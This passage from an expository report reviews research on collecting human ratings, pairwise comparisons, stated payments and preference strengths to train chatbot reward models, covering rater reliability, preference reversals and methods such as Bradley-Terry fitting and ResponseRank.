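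Agreement also depends on how much the items differ. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The question was as broad as PRISM's, but the answers came from a very small model based on GPT-2, which probably got many of them obviously wrong. In Sterna and colleagues' study, four of the chatbots never recognised that the user was ill. The students nearly always gave them the lowest rating, but the agreement statistic fell to around zero or below because the ratings barely varied. A developer should therefore expect lower reliability when comparing two good chatbots than when comparing a good one with a bad one, even with the same raters and the same question.

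### What averaging removes

If one rating isn't reliable enough, a developer can ask several people and take the average. Let r be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from error. If k people rate every item and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

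When r is 0.5, errors cause as much variation as real differences. Averaging four people's ratings cuts the variation from errors to a quarter, so real differences account for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variation in the averages. An r of 0.5 is a realistic starting point. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings of AI interpretations of text, which averaging four raters would raise to between 0.79 and 0.83.

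Vague questions need many more raters than clear ones. In Sterna and colleagues' study, on the measure that fits this formula, one student's ratings of whether the chatbot recognised the problem had a reliability of 0.82. For ratings of how often it explained psychology, the reliability was 0.28 with one student and 0.61 with all four. Reaching 0.80 would take eleven students. Rewriting a question may therefore improve reliability more than tripling the number of raters, and it costs less.

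Errors are often not independent. Four ratings by the same person share that person's leniency, and if four people see the replies in the same order, the same earlier reply may sway them all. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored the subjectivity of 250 texts twice. On the second round, they agreed better with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than either did with their own first scores. Something seems to have shifted both people's scores in the same direction, and averaging the scores would not remove that shift.

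Suppose raters like long replies as much as good ones, length is unrelated to quality, and individual errors cause as much variation as length and quality together. The reliability of one rating is 0.5, and averaging four raters' ratings raises it to 0.8, as before. But quality accounts for only 25% of the variation in single ratings and 40% of the variation in the averages. As more raters are added, reliability approaches 1, but quality never accounts for more than 50% of the variation in the averages.

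Votes on a French government website that compares chatbots show a shared bias of this kind. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2026, for some repeated questions, the site began randomly showing either a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or a stored one, which appeared all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. The site could remove this bias by displaying every answer the same way, but not by collecting more votes.

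## Rating and ranking the same answers

Unstable ratings are one reason developers usually ask people to compare two replies rather than score each one. Much of the practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used human judgments to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, allowing for a 10% chance that the person had picked at random. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, although nobody had written a reward for them.

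Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They observed this in their own work, not through an experiment.

### Perfect scores from a program

Their paper does test scores against comparisons, but the labels came from a program with access to each task's true reward, not from people. In one version, the labels showed which of two clips had earned more reward. In the other, they gave each clip's total reward, and the reward model was trained to predict that total by minimizing squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither version was consistently better on the Atari games.

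The test therefore shows which kind of label a reward model learns from more easily when every label is perfect, with no leniency, fatigue or private units involved. Christiano and colleagues think the scores did badly because the size of the rewards varied widely between robot clips. Suppose most clips earn between 1 and 10 points and a few earn 500. Predicting 450 for a 500-point clip adds 2,500 to the squared error, while predicting 10 for a 1-point clip adds only 81, so training mainly reduces the errors on the few large rewards. In the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, which removed the problem.

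This is a good reason to prefer comparisons, but it isn't evidence that people are better at comparing than at scoring. Testing that requires experiments with people, such as the laboratory tasks with circles and piano notes.

### Five hundred pairs judged both ways

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same chatbot replies. They took 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of the time. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 replies one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs and picked the better reply or called the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then turned the ratings into an order and checked it against the direct comparisons:

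| | Compared as equal | First reply preferred | Second reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First reply rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second reply rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs and different results for the other 59.4%. (The paper's text puts the human disagreement at 58% and gives 59.4% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that judged about 42,000 pairs, but its tables have these figures the other way round.)

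Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other produced a tie. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, and when both produced a winner, it was the same reply about two-thirds of the time. Ratings produce ties easily because two replies of similar quality often get the same score. If the researchers rounded the average ratings to whole numbers, as they did elsewhere in the paper, they created more ties, since averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6.

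That is still poor agreement, but much of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63% of the time, so the two formats disagreed about as much as people who all used the same format. The format may still have had some effect, because combined answers from three people ought to match better than one person's answer does.

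People can also rate the same reply very differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of each reply to a set of open-ended requests, and the ratings were much more spread out for some replies than for others.

GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, and they disagreed on 58% of pairs, so differences between people can't explain its results. But again most of the disagreement came from ties, and only 9% of pairs were reversals. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its answer.

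### Each format favours its own

Bansal and colleagues then trained two reward models on GPT-3.5's judgments, one on the ratings and one on the comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to a request. People judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table gives the increase in the share of wins over ordinary Alpaca replies, in percentage points:

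| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

In each test format, the reward model trained on the same kind of label did better. With 553 test requests, each share of wins has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the difference between 5.0 and 4.3 could easily be chance. The difference between 5.3 and 11.2 is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore report a bigger improvement than people would notice when rating the replies one at a time.

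### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Careful people can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

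Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Indifference can't explain this, because students felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 83% of the students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money. These students made every choice three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third time. By the paper's figures, they still priced the riskier bet higher 56% of the time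 after choosing the safer one, and made the opposite reversal 11% of the time after choosing the riskier one.

The explanation resembles anchoring. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the riskier bets were $3.56 too high on average, while those for the safer bets were almost exactly right. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number and pay more attention to the chance of winning. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices instead, the overpricing disappeared and the reversals became less common.

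These reversals are between choices and prices, which are not quite the same as rankings and ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that when people rate how attractive a bet is, the chance of winning influences them most, as it does when they choose. The reversals show that changing the kind of answer people have to give can change which features they weigh most, so they are indirect evidence about how people judge chatbot answers.

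### One dictionary or two

Preferences can reverse even when the scale stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered an average of about $24 for the smaller dictionary and about $20 for the larger one. The difference between those two averages could be chance, but the change in relative offers between students who saw both dictionaries and students who saw one is far too large to be.

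Hsee argues that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its cover, while someone who sees both can compare the numbers of entries. Hsee used this idea to predict a second reversal, in the salaries students would offer two programmers. One had better grades, and the other had more experience in an invented programming language. The experienced programmer got the higher offer when students saw both candidates, but the one with better grades did when each student saw only one. Students who saw only one candidate said afterwards that they had a much clearer idea of how good the grades were than of how much the experience meant.

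Another experiment Hsee describes is closer to rating and ranking replies. People judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they had to pick the more acceptable of two settlements, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. But when they rated the settlements one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies with reversals of this kind.

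Omissions may be the hardest thing to judge when people read a chatbot's reply on its own. An answer about income tax that leaves out a useful deduction can look complete until the reader sees another answer that includes it, while spelling and tone are obvious with or without a comparison. If Hsee is right, people who rate replies one at a time will give too little weight to omissions and more to style.

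Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing two replies from the effect of picking a winner. They had people rate both replies side by side, from 1 to 7. The resulting order differed from that given by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. They conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies. But some of the 58% is probably noise, and they don't report how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree. Their examples also conflict. In one, people who compared replies liked a dense reply that people who rated them had marked down. In the case described in the paper's abstract, raters favoured density and comparers favoured accuracy.

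Seeing both options improves some judgments but not all. In one experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. The separate judgments were clearly mistaken, since the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. But Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that such experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. A chatbot's user normally sees one reply. If that reply leaves out a tax deduction, the user loses money whether or not they notice, so the side-by-side judgment is better. But if one reply has twelve examples and the other has fifteen, people comparing them may choose based on a difference that would never have affected the user.

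### Calling single clips good or bad

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested both ratings and comparisons on the kind of task that Christiano and colleagues had used. Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating single clips of a simulated robot as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips. The ratings trained the robots about as well as the comparisons did, and sometimes better. People also found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

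People gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so they got through more clips by comparing.

White and colleagues argue that a comparison supplies only one bit of information and can't show that both clips are bad. But a rating with two categories also supplies at most one bit. If ratings had an advantage, it came from getting more labels in the same time or from learning which clips were good in absolute terms, not from a richer scale. One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight categories. Three to seven worked better than two or eight, roughly as Miller's limit would suggest, but each scale had only three runs, so the pattern may be luck.

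Their method adjusts for how strict each person is. It sorts the clips by predicted reward and sets the boundary between categories to match the proportions in that person's ratings, so it doesn't need to assume that the categories are equally far apart. If a strict person calls only 20% of clips good, the boundary falls below the top 20%. A lenient person who ranks the clips identically gets a lower boundary. In the experiment, each robot learned from one person, so strict and lenient people's ratings were never mixed. White and colleagues had also shown everyone examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand, which gave them a common reference. Chatbot developers who pool single ratings from hundreds of people have none of these advantages unless they build them in.

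But the robot learns nothing from ratings about how clips in the same category differ. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, to learn roughly what is good, and then using comparisons for finer distinctions.

### A matched test at NVIDIA

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried this combination on chatbot replies in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, showed people a request and two replies. People first rated each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness. They then picked the better reply and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call the replies equal.

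The two kinds of judgment agreed far more closely than in Bansal and colleagues' study. The correlation between the gap in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference was 0.90. This makes sense because the same people made both judgments, one right after the other, with both replies in front of them. Even so, people consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, a preference the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

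The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one reply is known to be better. A reward model is right when it gives that reply the higher score:

| Training labels | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a minimum gap between scores | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
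| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

In the weighted version, a "much better" counts three times as much in training as a "slightly better", but the reward model's two scores don't have to be any particular distance apart. The 0.3-point difference between ratings and weighted comparisons is well within the error of a test this size, so the two did about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Combining the two gave the best result, and a further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1.

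The result for ratings is impressive because RewardBench consists of comparisons, which might favour reward models trained on comparisons. But the people who gave these ratings could see both replies, so they could spot an omission in one by looking at the other. Ratings of replies seen alone may not do as well. The comparisons also weren't especially reliable to begin with. Agreement between people was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers and dropped the pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference.

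Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained on ratings for filtering data and those trained on comparisons for reinforcement learning. A model trained on ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful". The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which mean little except relative to the scores of other replies to the same request.

### Pass, fail and repaired scores

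A simple rating can also be more reliable than a comparison. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged AI-generated videos both ways. They agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed single videos on a defined criterion, such as whether bodies looked deformed, and 55% of the time when they compared two videos. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Agreement was probably lower for comparisons partly because two good videos are easy to pass but hard to rank.

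Lian and colleagues then turned the verdicts into comparisons by treating every video that passed as better than every video that failed. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these could pair videos from different requests, ranking a good video of a goldfish above a bad video of a car. Reward models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on pairs from the same request. The researchers also treated any two passing videos as a tie, to avoid training on small differences between videos that were already good enough.

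Comparing long texts is also slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long replies, about a hundred times as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters took to choose between two clips. When they also marked the good and bad passages, the average rose to only 455 seconds, because they spent most of the time reading carefully.

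Developers often still choose comparisons when AI models do the judging. *TaP* (2025) uses six models to compare replies, on the grounds that comparisons are more precise, although they require more resources. *Introspective X Training* (2026) normally uses a model to score documents one at a time, but switches to comparisons for carefully selected collections, where the scores bunch together. Each document then goes through seven comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a score.

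AI judges' ratings can conflict with their rankings, as people's do. In Wang, Zhan and colleagues' *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a model both scored and compared videos of robots, and in 20% of pairs the video with the higher score lost the comparison. Because the comparisons matched human judgments better, the researchers changed the scores to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which makes the scores 1, 3, 3 and 5.

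This removes every reversal from the training data, but some become ties, which Bansal and colleagues would still have counted as disagreements. The reward model trained on the repaired data was also still inconsistent. On new cases, its scores and comparisons were consistent 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the model that had supplied the original labels.

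## Asking how much a better answer is worth

A comparison records which reply is better but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two chatbots that answer the same three requests. Chatbot A answers a medical question correctly, while chatbot B makes a dangerous error. B has better spelling and style on the other two requests, so it wins two of the three comparisons. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall.

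How much better one reply is than another would not matter if training could produce the best reply to every request. But all of a chatbot's replies depend on the same internal settings, and developers usually penalise training for moving the chatbot far from where it started, so improving some replies can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples kept out of training while they trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. On 27% of the examples, the chatbot fitted the rater's choice less well after training than before. Some of these cases may reflect unusual choices by raters rather than real trade-offs, since training that follows most raters will fit unusual choices worse.

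### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always select the chatbot its developer prefers, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Suppose training can produce only two chatbots, one with a better medical answer and one with a better poem. Eva cares more about the medical answer, and Farid cares more about the poem. They agree on which medical answer is better and on which poem is better, so their comparisons are identical. The method must therefore produce the same chatbot for both, and either Eva or Farid will get the chatbot they don't prefer.

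Everyone in this proof agrees about the replies and makes no mistakes. Eva and Farid differ only in how much each request matters, which we can't learn by comparing replies to the same request.

Whitfill and Slocum apply the conditions of the utility theorem to whole chatbots and prove that a developer who meets those conditions is in effect adding up rewards across requests. Each request can have its own zero, so the missing zeros in chatbot data do little harm, but all requests must share one unit. If all three improvements in the opening example were worth 0.2, B would be ahead by 0.2. Multiplying the rewards for the medical request by 500 would leave every comparison between answers to the same request unchanged, but it would put A ahead by 99.6.

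The theorem shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how badly. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) estimate how large the failure can be for a simplified chatbot that has already learned a number of strategies. Training only determines which strategy the chatbot uses for each kind of request, and the chatbot can't distinguish between all requests. They prove that, for any training method, there are cases where the best achievable chatbot is better than the one the method produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. But it is a worst-case result, and ordinary training may do much better.

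A strategy that is rarely the best but never bad is especially likely to lose comparisons. Suppose a quick way of solving problems is worth 10, 10 and 0 on three problems, while a careful way is worth 9 on each. The quick way wins two of the three comparisons, but it is worth 20 in total and the careful way is worth 27. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, only one of which included reconsidering earlier steps. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them, and it mostly chose the answer without reconsideration. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since both answers were right, but training on such choices discourages reconsidering earlier steps, which helps on harder problems.

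Comparisons from many people lose information in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that populations with the same win rates can differ in which reply benefits them more overall. Suppose 60 people prefer reply X by 1 point and 40 prefer reply Y. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, X wins 60% of the time, whether those 40 people prefer Y by 1 point or by 10. But the total benefit is greater for X (60 points to 40) if they prefer Y by 1 point, and greater for Y (400 points to 60) if they prefer it by 10.

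### One judgment per pair

The Bradley-Terry formula produces distances between replies, but it calculates them from how often each reply wins, so fixing a spelling mistake can get as large a gap as correcting dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate. A reply that won once might win 55% of repeated comparisons, or 99%.

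A reward model can still learn something about how far apart two items are in value from comparisons of similar pairs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) simulated raters whose true values were known and trained small reward models on 50 comparisons at a time. The sizes of the predicted gaps had a correlation of about 0.5 with the sizes of the true ones. The correlation was no lower when the simulated raters never made a mistake, so it can't have depended on the raters being inconsistent. A more likely reason is that reward models tend to give similar items similar scores. Similar items did have similar values in these simulations, but changing one digit in a drug dose can make a reply dangerous while barely changing the text.

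Collecting repeated judgments would not necessarily solve the problem either, because, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi point out, one would have to know how inconsistency in the judgments relates to strength of preference. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, a reply's chance of winning is its value divided by the sum of the two values. A reply worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 90% of the time, and a reply worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.001 at the same rate. The improvement is a hundred times larger in the first pair, but repeating the comparisons would not reveal this difference.

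They also cite an earlier proof that asking a few questions about how much better or worse a reply is can remove most of the worst-case loss. For example, raters could flag especially bad replies or say how strongly they prefer one reply to another.

### Naming a price

Whitfill and Slocum ask raters for their willingness to pay. A rater sees a request and two replies, puts the better reply on top, and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

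The researchers then divide each rater's payments by the standard deviation of that rater's payments, a measure of how widely they spread. If one rater would pay $1, $2 and $6 for three improvements and another would pay $10, $20 and $60, the results are the same for both. Finally, they fit a reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two replies comes as close as possible to the rescaled payment w. It minimises the total, over all pairs, of

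(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

The chatbot is then trained to maximise the average reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this always selects the preferred chatbot if the payments equal the true differences in value and cover every possible pair of replies.

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a reply rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Jurors also answer in dollars, and their awards are erratic. But a juror usually sets only one award, so nobody can work out that juror's personal scale for dollar amounts. Whitfill and Slocum's five raters gave over 25,000 judgments, about 5,000 each on average, which is plenty to estimate how much each rater's dollar amounts vary.

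The raters were undergraduates and freelancers with experience of judging chatbots, and the replies came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They reported that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than only picking the better reply. The researchers also tried setting one reference improvement at 1 and asking for other values relative to it, much as a psychologist sets a modulus for loudness. The dataset includes both the monetary and the relative labels.

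In one example, a rater valued the improvement at only 0.13, because both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and the better one was just more formal and informative. In another, the improvement got 6.34. The request was for common data structures, and the worse reply was only "#NAME?". Spreadsheets show that error when they treat ordinary text as a formula, so the chatbot may never have written it.

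### Whether the payments helped

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on comparisons alone, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error. They argue that the two models' errors would have been similar if the payments had been only noise.

But the test uses the same kind of label that one of the models was trained on, so that model could score better without learning which improvements matter. Suppose raters pay $1 or $3 at random. A model trained on payments would learn to predict $2 for every pair, for an average squared error of 1. Training on comparisons doesn't keep a model's gaps near $2, and a model that predicted 6 for every pair would have an error of 17. Whitfill and Slocum put the payments on the same scale as typical Bradley-Terry scores for training, which reduces this advantage but may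 not remove it. Raters could also share a bias, such as paying more for longer replies, and the model trained on their payments would then do better by copying that bias.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem by asking people which whole chatbot they prefer. The two chatbots differed on only three requests, so raters could judge them as a whole. The raters also compared the replies to each request and named payments. The method based on payments picked the chatbot the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and the method based on comparisons did so in 83%. The two methods picked different chatbots in 48 cases, where payments were right 44 times and comparisons 16 times. (Both count as right if the rater had no preference.)

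This is the best evidence for asking raters to name payments, although comparisons alone were usually enough. The raters may have reached their overall verdict by roughly adding up the payments they had just named. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which can exaggerate an effect if the pilot data stay in the sample.

Whitfill and Slocum next trained chatbots on about 200,000 pairs of answers, labeled by an existing reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. Training on how much better one answer scored produced an average reward 50% higher than training only on which answer scored better. Because these labels had no errors, the result shows how much it could help to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer if they reported it perfectly.

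Finally, they trained chatbots on the real payments, adapting DPO to save computing. In the first five rows of the table, the figure is how often the trained chatbot favoured the reply that the rater had preferred:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
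| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the chatbot trained on payments did worse on style and better on substance, and the AI model that judged importance had not seen the payments. But both chatbots were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. When they changed how strongly training kept the chatbot near its starting point, the figure for all pairs with payments ranged from 34% to 65%, a much larger gap than most of the differences in the table. Payments did at least as well as comparisons at every setting. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot trained on payments won 55% more often, but both chatbots still won less than one time in ten. The two chatbots were within half a point of each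 other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Equal spread and equal stakes

The raters said what they would pay but did not have to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Even if raters exaggerated, rescaling would remove any exaggeration that was the same for every pair, but it would not remove anchoring or the tendency of stated payments to rise too little with the size of the benefit.

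That tendency matters here because the medical example depends on a rater being willing to pay 500 times as much for the correct advice as for better style. The rescaled payments in the dataset had a single peak and few extreme values, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that combining the raters caused no problems. But if a few corrections mattered hundreds of times more than the rest, some of the payments should be extreme. Either the dataset contained few such corrections or the raters understated their importance, as people did when they offered about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The raters also didn't ask the medical questions themselves, and may not know what to pay for advice about an illness they don't have.

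Rescaling adds an assumption about how much each rater should count. Whitfill and Slocum justify rescaling with a proof that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves a preference unchanged. That is true for one person's labels, but when a developer pools labels from several people and divides each person's by a different constant, the constants determine each person's weight.

Suppose one rater sees only medical questions and would pay $20, $40 and $90 for three corrections, while another sees only poems and would pay 20, 40 and 90 cents. After each rater's amounts are rescaled separately, their labels are identical, and the reward model learns that fixing a poem matters as much as fixing medical advice, which is the mistake the payments were supposed to prevent. Giving raters a random mix of requests would avoid this, but a rater who has more at stake would still count the same as everyone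 else.

There are reasons to accept that. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that rescaling stops anyone from outweighing the others by reporting enormous values, and mentions the older objection that one person's utility can't be compared with another's at all. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), such comparisons make sense only if some common unit, real or imagined, adds the same amount to everyone's utility, and no such unit exists if people's preferences differ too much. Money would qualify if an extra dollar were worth the same to everybody. But once a developer has rescaled the payments, a dollar from one rater no longer equals a dollar from another, so the labels depend on the assumption that everyone's stakes are equally spread.

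Five raters are also very few. Each pair in the training data had only one rater, and the raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. A chatbot trained on these labels learns the priorities of five people, and one of them could have a large influence.

### Slightly better or much better

A rater can also describe the strength of a preference in words. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to give it a value, and many datasets already include such labels. The developer still has to turn these labels into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels equally by default, which makes the third level worth three times the first.

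Weak preferences may also be too unstable to use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better".

A rater can also judge which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses this method, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the rater. It keeps the advantages of comparing and can connect different requests, since a rater can say that the gap between two medical answers is larger than the gap between two poems. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of the gaps determines the utilities once a zero and a unit are chosen.

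### Strength from speed and agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues try to find that order without asking raters anything extra. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a program can rank comparisons by response time. But some people are generally faster than others, so the researchers' method, ResponseRank, ranks a comparison only against others by the same rater, or within some other group with roughly comparable response times. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't assume that a choice made twice as fast reflects a preference twice as strong.

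Their example has four comparisons by one rater. Each has an a and a b reply, and the last column shows gaps in reward that would fit the ranking:

| Preferred reply | Response time | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ over b₁ | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| a₂ over b₂ | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| b₃ over a₃ | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| b₄ over a₄ | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | none | 0 |

The anchor is an imaginary comparison with a gap fixed at 0. Every real comparison ranks above it, which teaches the reward model to score the preferred reply higher than the other one. The order of the real comparisons teaches it which gaps should be larger. The probability that the fastest comparison comes first in the ranking is

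e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.9 + e^0.5 + e^0)

or about 41%. The method then removes that comparison, calculates the probability that the next one comes first among the rest, and continues to the end. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking, and training adjusts the reward model to make it as high as possible. With one comparison and the anchor, the calculation reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can mix in comparisons that have no response time. (Two of the times in the example are tied. In practice, the method puts ties in separate rankings.)

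In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to predict new choices equally well. Grouping the response times was essential because the simulated raters worked at very different speeds. Ranking everyone's times together reduced accuracy to 70% to 73%, compared with 78% to 82% with grouping and 76% to 78% for Bradley-Terry training.

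Real response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of chatbot replies, with four judgments for each pair. On a benchmark for reward models, using response times gave a score of 47.2, about the same as random rankings (47.7) and below Bradley-Terry training (52.6). The recorded times depended much more on the length of the text than on how strongly people agreed. They also included the time people spent answering other questions about the replies, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear gave a score of 53.2, but the improvement over Bradley-Terry training could easily be chance.

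Agreement between the four raters worked better. Ranking pairs by agreement raised the score to 55.6 and matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Putting the same agreement scores directly into Bradley-Terry training barely helped, so the ranking seems to have made the difference. But measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, so raters do more work overall. If ordinary training needs 100 pairs judged once, ResponseRank needs about 70 pairs judged four times, or 280 judgments.

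Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a driving program, taking the strength of each preference from the simulator's rewards. This generally worked better than Bradley-Terry training, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Even accurate response times and agreement scores would not solve the problem of the medical error, because both measure how easily people can tell which reply is better. Four raters may all spot a spelling mistake within a second, but take a minute over a wrong drug dose and split two against two. ResponseRank would then score the spelling mistake as the more important difference.

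## Scoring medical advice with checklists

A developer can decide before anyone reads a reply that a wrong drug dose will lower the score more than a spelling mistake. To do this, the developer writes a rubric, a list of specific yes-or-no criteria with points attached. Raters then only decide which criteria a reply meets, and a formula turns their answers into a score.

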